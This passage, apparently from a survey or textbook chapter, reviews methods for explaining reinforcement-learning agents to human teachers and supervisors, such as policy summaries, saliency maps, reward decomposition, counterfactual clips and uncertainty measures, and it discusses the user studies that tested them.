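
1. The leader plays, and at every state the program checks which action the follower would have chosen.
2. When the two choices differ, the program lets the follower play on alone for a few steps and records where it goes.
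3. The program returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader's choice.
4. After ten games, it scores each pair of recorded paths and keeps the five highest-scoring pairs that don't overlap too much.
5. It then repeats the whole process with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which situations come up.

Many disagreements don't matter. Two cars may overtake a truck on different sides and end up in the same place. The score therefore depends on where the paths lead. The program rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, since two agents may use very different scales. It then adds both agents' valuations of the last state on each path and takes the difference:

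$$\text{Im} = \big|\,V(s_{\text{leader}}) - V(s_{\text{follower}})\,\big|, \qquad V(s) = V_1(s) + V_2(s)$$

Suppose the two agents value the end of the leader's path at 0.9 and 0.8, and the end of the follower's path at 0.3 and 0.4. The totals are 1.7 and 0.7, so the disagreement scores 1.0. Now suppose each agent values its own destination at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2. Both totals are 1.1, so the disagreement scores zero. The formula therefore favours cases in which both agents rate the same destination as worse. It can miss a pure difference in taste, such as one car preferring speed and the other distance, though that may be what the teacher wants to see.

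In the first user study, 74 people compared three Frogger agents. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent with limited vision 55,000, and an agent with less training 50,000. People who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries often failed to pick the better agent. Some thought the expert was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir trace to a single clip of the frog hopping between logs. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better on all three pairs of agents, although they were no more confident or satisfied.

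In the second study, 45 people watched cars on a simulated highway and judged which of two had more of a trait, such as a preference for speed. The advantage of DISAGREEMENTS was much less clear here. It did significantly better for one pair of cars, mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car happened to show that car only in the bottom lane. On one question about the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though not significantly.

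It is hard to say how much of the success in Frogger came from the choice of moments, because the DISAGREEMENTS videos also showed both agents on one screen in the same situation, while the HIGHLIGHTS videos showed them separately. To separate the two effects, a study would also have to show both agents together in randomly chosen situations.

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* found a similar limit to careful selection. People identified the better of two robots with high accuracy from clips picked by an adaptive search, and with moderate accuracy from the first clips available. But about 70% agreed that the search's summaries made it easy to tell the worst of three robots from the middle one, compared with 80% for the first clips.

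### Did the feedback help?

A human teacher may need to compare an agent's policies from before and after the teacher's feedback, because feedback doesn't always improve an agent, even though people tend to assume it does. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether the right demonstration helps teachers notice when an update has made the agent worse.

The agent collected coloured balls on a small grid and had to avoid lava. Participants knew the points for each. They watched the agent, marked the moves they disagreed with and supplied better ones. The program then searched a set of already trained policies for the one that agreed most with all their corrections so far, and offered it as the update. There were five such rounds. One group was told only that the agent had changed. The other groups saw the old and new policies side by side, on the board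 where they had given feedback, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

Seeing the board with the largest difference made people significantly better at telling whether an update had helped, especially when it had done harm. Participants who saw a comparison could also reject the update, so they could keep out a worse policy by judging correctly.

The program found the board where the two policies' scores differed most by scoring both with the known points for balls and lava. That calculation isn't possible when teachers give feedback because nobody can write down a score. The board with the largest difference can also be unrepresentative. If an update gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses six on an eighteenth, it is better by about 0.6 points on average, but the teacher would see only the board where it lost. Showing a random board as well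 would make the teacher less likely to misjudge the update.

### Examples that let a viewer predict the agent

A teacher may want to know what an agent will do in situations that no clip has shown. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treat this as a teaching problem. They look for the examples from which a viewer could best work out the rest of the policy:

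$$\max_{T}\; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

$T$ is a set of $k$ states with the agent's action in each, and $M$ is a model of how the viewer generalises. $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy as the viewer reconstructs it, $\pi^*$ is the real policy, and $\rho$ measures how similar they are. A program needs a stand-in for the viewer to solve this, and the researchers tried two.

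One stand-in for a human viewer uses imitation learning, which maps states directly to actions. It finds the most similar situation in the summary and expects the agent to do the same thing again. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from behaviour what the agent is rewarded for, then plans how to get it. Suppose a clip shows Pac-Man turning left at a junction, past two ordinary pellets, to reach a power pellet. At a similar junction where the next power pellet is to the right, the first stand-in predicts another left turn and the second predicts a right turn.

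The two stand-ins need different examples. For imitation, the program links similar states in a network and spreads the known actions along the links. It adds examples one at a time, choosing whichever leaves the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere. For inverse reinforcement learning, the program assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as pellets eaten. Every choice the agent makes rules out some weights. If Pac-Man gives up two ordinary pellets for one power pellet, and nothing else differs, a power pellet must be worth at least twice as much to him as an ordinary one. The program looks for a small set of clips that together rule out all the weights that the whole policy rules out.

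Lage and colleagues then tested what happens when the program assumes the wrong kind of viewer. One test environment was a gridworld, a board of coloured squares in which each colour carries a different reward. The figures below show the share of unseen squares on which each simulated viewer correctly predicted the agent's move, for the two summaries that they later showed to people. Guessing would give 0.20.

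| Program chose the examples for | Viewer imitates | Viewer infers goals |
|---|---|---|
| A viewer who imitates | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| A viewer who infers goals | 0.24 | 0.91 |

*Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) tested summaries on two kinds of simulated viewer, with no human participants. Both kinds could do little or no better than chance when given the wrong examples. Some summaries worked fairly well for both in a small Pac-Man game and an HIV treatment simulator, but none did in a gridworld.

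People were less predictable than either model. In the main study, 147 participants each saw one summary and predicted nine further actions. Those in the HIV task saw bar charts of a patient's blood measurements and predicted which drugs the agent would give. Of these participants, 78% described something like imitation, and only one described inferring a goal. Their average accuracy was 0.45 with the summary for imitators, compared with 0.33 with the other summary and 0.25 for guessing.

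In the gridworld, the choice of summary made no significant difference, with averages of 0.38 and 0.37. Averages differed more with how people reasoned. The 20 participants whose explanations suggested that they had inferred a goal averaged 0.66, and the 11 who had apparently imitated averaged 0.27. These groups were small, and because participants were not assigned a way of reasoning, the difference may partly reflect skill or effort. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours of the squares mattered.

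A program that picks examples to suit a model of the viewer can therefore fail even if its calculations are correct. Lage and colleagues suggest involving the actual viewer in the selection. One way is to test people as they learn. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes lessons in which the demonstrations gradually get harder, with tests in between, and people who answer incorrectly see extra demonstrations. Another way is to estimate the viewer's beliefs. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes doing this with Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each possible belief as the viewer sees more examples.

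### When to take over

A supervisor doesn't need to be able to predict an agent in every situation. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) considers someone who can stop an agent at any moment and take over for a fixed number of steps, with a fixed penalty for doing so. Suppose a car's software would earn 42 points over the next stretch and a human driver would earn 50. The driver should take over if the penalty is 5 points but not if it is 10, assuming the stretch ends in an equally good position either way.

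A summary for this purpose can leave out a lot. If a self-driving car changes lanes for no reason on an empty road, the passenger loses nothing by failing to predict it. Menkes and colleagues propose three ways to score a candidate summary. Two of them train several models to estimate the agent's Q-values from the summary alone. One of these checks how much the models still disagree, relative to models trained on all the data, and the other checks how far their average estimates are from those of the fully trained models. The remaining score trains a classifier to imitate the agent from the summary and measures how much probability it gives to the agent's real actions in new situations:

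$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in \tilde D} \ln P(a \mid s)$$

Here $\tilde D$ is a set of recorded states and actions that the classifier has not seen. There are too many possible summaries to check each one, so a genetic algorithm starts with random summaries, combines parts of those that score well, and repeats the process.

A user study with 160 people tested only the imitation score. The agent drove well in three lanes of a highway, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or, in another version, only braked. Participants watched a summary of five episodes, chosen for either high or low scores. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over from the agent. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to identify the left lane as the problem.

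This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a summary designed for stopping an agent works better than an ordinary one. The study compared it with a summary that scored badly, not with HIGHLIGHTS or random clips. The score also leaves out the drawbacks of taking over and the harm a mistake would do. It measures general predictability, which Menkes and colleagues had themselves argued might be the wrong target.

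The difference would matter most for rare faults. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of states. A summary that raises the classifier's probability for the agent's action in those states from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the score by about 0.02. Another summary that raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.85 in all other states increases the score by about 0.06. The algorithm would choose the second summary, and the supervisor would learn nothing about the fault. In the experiment, the fault covered one whole lane out of four, so it was much harder to miss.

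Adding more crashes to the summary could cause a different problem. In a pilot study, participants saw a summary of an agent and had to pick out that agent from among others. If the summary contained collisions, they tended to choose a scene with collisions, regardless of the cars' speeds and lane changes. A supervisor who reacts similarly might remember that the car crashes but not when.

### Matching the rule to the question

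The choice of rule depends on what the teacher wants to know, and also on what data is available.

| The teacher's question | Suitable rule | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do when a lot is at stake? | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Reasonably accurate Q-values and a measure of similarity |
| What does it usually do, and where might it need help? | Frequent and infrequent states together | A record of visits |
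| How does it get out of trouble? | A sequence from a minimum to a maximum | A record of transitions and the agent's state values |
| Which of two agents is better? | DISAGREEMENTS | Both agents' Q-values and a simulator that can return to an earlier moment |
| Did my feedback help? | The situation where the old and new policies' scores differ most, plus a random one | Both policies and a way to score them |
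| What will it do in a new situation? | Examples chosen for reconstruction | A good guess about how this viewer generalises |
| When should I take over? | Examples chosen by the imitation score, if faults are common | Recorded play and enough examples of each fault |

Some questions occur to a teacher only after watching the agent. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a system that lets viewers answer such questions by requesting clips of particular situations. In one task, participants had to find out what made a car go out of control. It drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car. To test whether the lane alone was the trigger, a viewer would need to see the car in that lane with no other car below it, and an importance score would be unlikely to select such an uneventful moment.

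## Adding reasons to a clip: saliency maps, reward bars and alternative actions

A clip can show Pac-Man turning left at a junction, but the viewer has to guess whether the agent was heading for a pellet or avoiding a ghost. A teacher who guesses wrong may correct the wrong thing. Researchers have tried to supply the reason by colouring the parts of the screen that affected the decision, drawing bars for the rewards the agent expects, or showing what would have happened after a different move.

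### Computing a saliency map

Saulières distinguishes three ways to compute a saliency map, the colour overlay that marks what affected a decision. Perturbation methods alter part of the image and measure how much the agent's output changes. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Attention methods use a network that weights the regions of its input, and the map displays those weights.

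Greydanus and colleagues describe a perturbation method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). It blurs one small patch of the screen at a time:

1. The program gives the agent the original frame $I$ and records its output, which is a score for each action and an estimate of how good the state is.
2. It makes a blurred copy of the whole frame, $A(I)$, and picks a pixel $(i,j)$.
3. It blends the two images so that only the area around that pixel is blurry:

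$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \circ (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I) \circ M(i,j)$$

4. It gives the blended frame to the agent and scores the pixel by how far the action scores $\pi$ have moved:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(\Phi(I,i,j)) \rVert^2$$

5. It repeats this across the frame and adds the scores to the picture as a colour.

The mask $M$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The number is highest at the chosen pixel and falls with distance from it. The symbol $\circ$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask is 0.75, a pixel with a brightness of 200 and a blurred brightness of 80 becomes 110. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023), which restates the formulas, gives the mask a standard deviation of five pixels.

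Suppose the agent's scores for left, right, up and down are 2, 1, 0 and 0. If blurring a ghost on the right changes them to 1, 3, 0 and 0, the ghost's saliency is ½(1 + 4) = 2.5. If blurring an empty corner changes only the score for right, from 1 to 1.1, the corner's saliency is 0.005. The map therefore highlights the ghost but not the corner. Greydanus and colleagues show these saliency values in blue, and use red for a second map that shows changes in the agent's estimate of the state's value.

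Testing every pixel takes a lot of computation. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes blurring a circle around every $r$th pixel, where $r$ is the radius of the circle, and interpolating the saliency of the pixels in between. With a radius of five and a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, the agent evaluates about 290 altered frames instead of 7,056.

### A map for one particular move

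The blur method can mislead anyone who wants to know why the agent made a particular move, because its saliency score rises when any action's score changes. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which White's bishop traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but the method highlights it because removing it makes White's whole position worse.

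Their method, SARFA, converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the chosen move. The program removes a feature, such as a chess piece, and measures the drop in the chosen move's share, $\Delta p$. If removing the queen lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero. The program also calculates $K$, which is 1 if the other moves keep their shares relative to one another and falls towards 0 as those shares shift. The saliency of the feature combines the two numbers and is low if either of them is low:

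$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

$K$ is meant to discount features that matter only to other moves, but the discount can be too small. Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 1, and the agent chooses the first. Removing one piece lowers the chosen move's value to 1, which gives that piece a saliency of 0.39. Removing another piece leaves the chosen move's value at 2 but raises one of the alternatives to 3. That piece gets a saliency of 0.46, although it should score low by the researchers' definition.

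Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players. Each puzzle came with either no saliency map or one of three kinds. One kind was based on a method by Iyer and colleagues, which removes whole objects and measures how much the chosen move's Q-value changes.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
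| Blur method | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Object removal | 25% | 102 seconds |

Players did worse with two of the three maps than with no map. (The paper's text describes the object-removal maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts its own table.) The blur maps often confused players by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the solution. SARFA's success is good evidence that it highlights relevant pieces, but the players were solving puzzles, so a map of the pieces behind the right move worked as a hint. A teacher instead has to judge the agent's move, which may be wrong.

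### Better clips or added colours

Huber and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people understand an agent, and whether they help more than a better choice of clips. They divided 133 people into four groups. Two groups saw random clips of Pac-Man agents, and two saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-duplicates. One group in each pair also saw a saliency map overlaid in green on the video.

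Huber and colleagues made their saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, until it reaches the pixels. In most of the layers that process the image, they followed only the strongest contributor to each neuron, which keeps the coloured area small.

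The three agents had trained with different rewards. One played for the normal score, one earned rewards only for power pellets, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Participants watched five clips of each agent, described its strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They gained points for relevant objects and lost points for irrelevant ones. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which should play on their behalf.

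| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects, all three agents | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

The choice of clips had a larger effect than the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores both with and without maps, and it significantly improved the choices between agents when there were no maps. The maps produced no significant improvements, but they came closest in two cases. With random clips, they raised correct choices from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, they raised the average score for written descriptions of strategy from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents responded to the area right around Pac-Man.

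The maps may even have done harm. With random clips, the object score was 1.50 without maps and 0.73 with them. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps helped, and got a p-value of 0.965. A test for harm would have given roughly 0.04. Nobody had predicted this result, so it needs replication, but it fits the chess study, in which an unhelpful map was worse than no map.

Most participants seem to have ignored the colours. Fewer than one in three of their justifications in the strategy task mentioned the green areas, and some people found them hard to follow on a moving picture. In pilot studies, some people misread colour spread over the screen as the sign of a good agent, because the agent seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. The 17 participants in the comparison task who had studied or researched AI did better with maps than without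 them, but each group had only four or five of these people, so the evidence is weak.

The saliency maps were also nearly the same whichever action they were meant to explain, so they could show that the agent responded to a ghost, but not why it went left rather than right.

### Stories about the colours

Even a viewer who studies a saliency map carefully can draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

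Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories by changing the game itself and checking whether the map changed as the story predicted.

The most famous example comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A ball that gets through a gap in the wall can hit the bricks at the top. In one frame the map lit up the gap, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the gap should stay bright wherever it is. But it became dimmer when the researchers shifted the bricks left and brighter when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

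Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, displays the player's score on the screen, and the score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. The agent may have used the score to keep track of where it was in the game. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random values. The agent's results got worse to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the agent responded to the score, but it did not show which changes would harm the agent's results most.

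From watching the maps, the researchers had also got the impression that enemies in Amidar become brighter as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between brightness and distance was weak and differed in direction from one enemy to another, and moving the enemies made almost no difference. In this case, the researchers had misjudged the maps before trying to explain them.

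Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but need other evidence to support them. They tested one training method on two games, so such explanations might fit other agents better. The Breakout map may also have been accurate even though the explanation drawn from it was wrong. If the network responds more strongly to gaps on the right, the map should be brighter there. Huber and colleagues offer some support for trusting the maps. When they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, their maps changed, so the maps did depend on what the agent had learned. But a teacher who sees a bright gap still can't conclude that the agent is aiming at it, and would have to move the gap to find out.

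*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes an agent that chooses what to highlight by predicting what a viewer would conclude from each possible highlight. In a small world of coloured cells, it highlighted obstacles and the cells that earned it a reward. It left out other colours because highlighting them would have suggested that it was seeking those instead. The results are preliminary and don't include a measure of people's understanding. Highlights chosen this way would also depend on a good model of the viewer, and Lage and colleagues found that people reason about agents in different ways.

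### Reward bars

A saliency map shows where the agent's information comes from, but not whether the agent expects something good or bad there. Reward decomposition addresses this by splitting the expected reward into named components. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each component $c$ and picks the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the components are pellets and ghosts, and Pac-Man has two possible moves.

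| Move | Pellets | Ghosts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60 | −10 | 50 |
| Right | 90 | −50 | 40 |

The totals show only that the agent rates left 10 points higher than right. The components add that it predicts 30 fewer points from pellets on the left but 40 fewer points lost to ghosts. On screen, each number is a coloured bar. An agent that predicted 50 points from pellets on the left, 40 on the right and no losses to ghosts on either side would have the same totals and make the same move for a different reason.

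Van Seijen and colleagues originally split rewards in this way to make learning easier, and Juozapaitis and colleagues later proposed showing the components to people. The bars have an advantage over most saliency maps because the agent chooses actions by adding up these numbers. The numbers can still be inaccurate estimates of reward in the game, as any Q-value can.

Septon, Huber and colleagues combined the bars with policy summaries in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They ran two studies, one with 127 people using a simulated highway and one with 159 people using Pac-Man. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS summaries or randomly sampled moments, with or without bars. They then judged which of two rewards an agent prioritised, such as those for driving fast and for staying in the right-hand lane, or whether it prioritised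 neither.

People who saw reward bars did significantly better in both games. The choice of moments mattered less than in the saliency study. HIGHLIGHTS significantly outperformed random sampling only in Pac-Man, and only without bars. With bars, it made no significant difference overall, although it may have helped when an agent's preferences were close in strength. For example, one highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its preferences correctly 55% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and bars, 44% with random moments and bars, and 26% or less without bars. The margins of error for the 55% and the 44% overlap.

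Two features of the study probably favoured the bars. The groups without bars watched videos, while the groups with bars saw still images, because bars take time to read, and the still images may have helped people concentrate. Participants were also asked which reward mattered more, which was almost the same as reading the chart, since the bars showed a number for each reward. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. A teacher who wanted to know whether the car would crash in heavy traffic would learn less from a bar for speed.

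### What the other move would have led to

Reward bars show what the agent expects, but not what happens. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir describe COViz, which they designed to show viewers the outcome of a move the agent did not make. COViz adapts DISAGREEMENTS, the method for comparing two agents, to a single agent.

At each moment of a simulated drive, the program forces the car to take the agent's second-best action and then lets the agent follow its policy again, recording seven steps in all. It then returns to that moment and continues with the action the agent preferred. In the video, a red rectangle marks the alternative car, which starts on top of the real one and moves away as their paths separate. To choose four moments for a summary, the program scores each by the difference in value between the two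 end points, as DISAGREEMENTS does, but uses only this agent's valuation.

In two user studies, participants judged which rewards mattered most to three highway agents. Each of the 115 people in the first study saw one kind of explanation, while each of the 49 in the second saw all three kinds that went beyond a plain summary.

| Explanation | Correct answers, study 1 | Correct answers, study 2 |
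|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | not included |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study didn't have that problem and gave nearly the same result. The researchers call the scores for single explanations better than random, which is true if participants had three possible answers, as in the earlier study of reward bars, but not if they had two.

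The program forces only one action, so the two paths can be almost identical, which makes the agent's choice look unimportant. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. They also suggest letting viewers choose the alternative. This would suit a teacher who thinks the car should have braked, even if the agent ranked braking fourth.

### When the reward should arrive

Neither bars nor a short alternative clip show when the agent expects to be rewarded. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, change the agent's estimator so that it predicts each of the next $N$ rewards separately. An ordinary Q-value adds them all up, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$:

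$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, \mathbb{E}[r_{t+i}]$$

Temporal reward decomposition estimates the expected reward at each future time step separately. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and Pac-Man can turn left towards three ordinary pellets or right towards a power pellet.

| Move | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 27.1 |
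| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.2 | 27.1 |

The Q-values are equal, but a chart of the expected reward at each step would show that the agent expects no reward from the right turn until the fourth move. The chart would also show that this reward is uncertain. If the only reward available at that step is a power pellet worth 50 points, an expected reward of 37.2 means that the agent estimates about a 74% chance of getting it.

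An estimator can learn such predictions from ordinary play because they must be consistent with each other. The reward the agent expects four steps from now should match, on average, the reward it expects three steps ahead after making its next move. Towers and colleagues also use the separate predictions to identify which parts of the screen matter for near and distant rewards, and to compare how different actions would affect future rewards.

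*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the Q-value by both component and time. A chart could show a gain of 10 points from a pellet on the second step and a loss of 5 to a ghost on the fourth. This is more precise than a single bar for ghosts, but with four components and ten steps, the viewer would have 40 numbers to read for every action.

### Questions about a treatment policy

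Viewers may not need all of that information at once. *Why?* (2021) presents PolicyExplainer, an interface that lets people ask why an agent chose an action, why it didn't choose another and when it would choose a given action, and answers each question with a visualisation. One of the policies it explains comes from healthcare, where a doctor might want to know why the agent recommends one treatment over another.

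In a controlled user study, participants preferred the visual answers to explanations in computer-generated text. The visual answers also increased trust in the agent's decisions, including among healthcare experts. More trust is an improvement only if the decisions are good, and a good explanation of a harmful recommendation should reduce a teacher's trust. The system also works less well when there are extremely many possible states or when the agent's inputs, such as single pixels, mean nothing to a person, so it suits a table of blood measurements better than an Atari screen.

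### When an overlay is worth the attention

People's opinions of an overlay are a poor guide to whether it helps them. In the second COViz study, 57% of participants ranked COViz alone first and 53% ranked the combination last, although they answered most accurately with the combination. One participant called the combination "too confusing". In the first study, people who saw only clips gave the highest average satisfaction rating and the fewest correct answers, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

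Showing less at a time might reduce the effort without losing the benefit. Huber and colleagues propose starting with a policy summary and adding a saliency map only when the viewer asks for one. Amitai and colleagues suggest letting viewers control how much they see at once. These plans are untested, and they rely on viewers knowing when they need more.

The usefulness of an explanation also depends on the type of feedback the teacher gives. The contractors who compared Atari clips for Christiano and colleagues judged only what they could see happen. For that task, an explanation would take time to read and shouldn't change the answer. An explanation is more useful to a teacher who has to correct the agent. Suppose Pac-Man runs into a ghost on the way to some pellets. The clip would look the same whether or not the agent foresaw the danger, but the reward bars would differ. If the bar for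 ghosts was close to zero, the agent did not foresee the danger and probably needs more practice near ghosts. If the bars showed a loss of 50 to ghosts and a gain of 90 from pellets, the agent foresaw the danger and accepted it, so the teacher should consider changing the reward.

Reward bars have the strongest results of the single overlays, but they are the hardest to use with a reward learned from human teachers, because somebody has to name the components before training starts. A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons normally gives one number for each step, without separate values for pellets and ghosts. To get meaningful bars, its designers would have to build it from named parts and ask teachers questions whose answers distinguish those parts. Saliency maps and COViz don't need named rewards, but the teacher has to work out from colours or paths what the agent is pursuing.

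## Measuring an agent's uncertainty and drawing it

A clip shows what an agent did, and reward bars show what it expected to gain. A teacher also needs to know where the agent is uncertain. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) studied this with mathematical models of teachers. The modelled teachers significantly overestimated what the robot had learned when it gave no sign of it, but could track its progress accurately in most conditions when it did. To provide such a sign, a designer has to choose a number to show and a way to draw it, and either choice can mislead the teacher.

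### Five measures at one junction

Suppose Pac-Man can turn left or right at a junction. He has turned left thousands of times, and that route takes him past a ghost, so the points he earns depend on which way the ghost moves. The right turn leads into a part of the maze he has rarely visited. Three separately trained copies of the agent's estimator each predict the points that follow each turn with bad luck and with good luck, which are equally likely.

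| Copy | Left, bad luck | Left, good luck | Right, bad luck | Right, good luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 102 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 102 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 102 | 70 | 90 |

The average is 52 for left and 50 for right, and the agent goes left 60% of the time.

If an agent chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the entropy of its choices is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or 0.97 bits. This is close to the maximum of 1 bit for two moves because the split is nearly even. The entropy would be the same if both moves were excellent or both were fatal. An agent that always takes its top-rated move has an entropy of zero, however little it has learned.

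The right turn could be worth anything from 20 to 80 points on average, depending on which copy is correct, so the choice could matter a lot even though the two best Q-values differ by only 2 points.

The spread of the predicted returns shows how much the return depends on luck. Its standard deviation is 50 points for turning left and 10 for turning right. To learn this spread, the agent needs distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of possible returns as well as their average. A viewer who mistook the spread for a lack of knowledge would worry about the left turn, even though the agent knows it well.

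Ensemble disagreement measures how much the copies' averages differ. For left, every copy's average is 52, so the disagreement is zero. For right, the averages are 20, 50 and 80, with a standard deviation of about 24. This measure does pick out the unfamiliar turn, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the copies share.

A program can also measure uncertainty without using the agent's predictions, by calculating how far a state is from the nearest one that has received feedback. Suppose the program describes each state by Pac-Man's distances to a ghost and to a power pellet, and the teacher has rated a state with distances of 3 and 4. Turning left leads to a state with distances of 3 and 5, which is 1 unit from the rated state. Turning right leads to 6 and 8, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units away. This method works even for a badly trained agent, but it depends on how states are described.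 If the description omits whether the ghosts are edible, two states that call for opposite moves can be zero units apart. A nearby rating also doesn't help if it was wrong or the agent learned nothing from it.

### When all the copies are wrong

Copies that learn from the same games also all miss whatever those games left out. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) examines ensembles whose members differ only in the randomness of their training. Such an ensemble captures the uncertainty that comes from this randomness, which appears to be the larger part, but not the uncertainty that comes from having seen one set of data instead of another. Training each copy on a different sample, as Christiano and colleagues did with their reward predictors, captures some of the uncertainty that comes from the data.

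Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, also count the distance between the predictions and the target the agent is learning to match. Suppose all three copies predict 52 for the left turn, but the targets average 12. The disagreement is still zero, but the mistake shows up as a squared error of 1,600. The target is only a partial check, because it includes the agent's own estimate of what happens later.

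An ensemble of several copies also takes more computing than a single model. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) presents a single-model method that needs much less computing than large ensembles and whose estimates perform comparably. Uncertainty in value estimates is still difficult to handle, though. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports practical difficulties in representing it reliably in deep networks and in passing it back from later states to earlier ones.

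### Missing knowledge and bad luck

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more learning can reduce it, and aleatoric if it comes from chance. Sequeira and Gervasio use visit counts to estimate the probability of an outcome, dividing the number of times it followed an action by the number of times the agent took that action. The estimate is 0.8 whether a ghost gave chase in 4 of 5 attempts or in 800 of 1,000. After 5 attempts, the true probability could easily be 0.5, and a few more attempts would improve the estimate. After 1,000, the estimate is reliable, but the agent still can't predict what the ghost will do next time.

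For an ensemble that predicts whole distributions, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use a formula by Clements and colleagues that splits the total variance into these two parts:

$$\mathbb{V}_{\tau,\psi}[\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\mathbb{V}_{\psi}(\theta)\big] + \mathbb{V}_{\tau}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\psi}(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is a predicted return, $\psi$ is the copy that made the prediction and $\tau$ is the level of luck. The first term on the right is the copies' disagreement at each level of luck, averaged over the levels. The second term averages the copies' predictions at each level and then measures how much that average changes with luck.

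| Move | Disagreement | Chance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Right | 600 | 100 | 700 |

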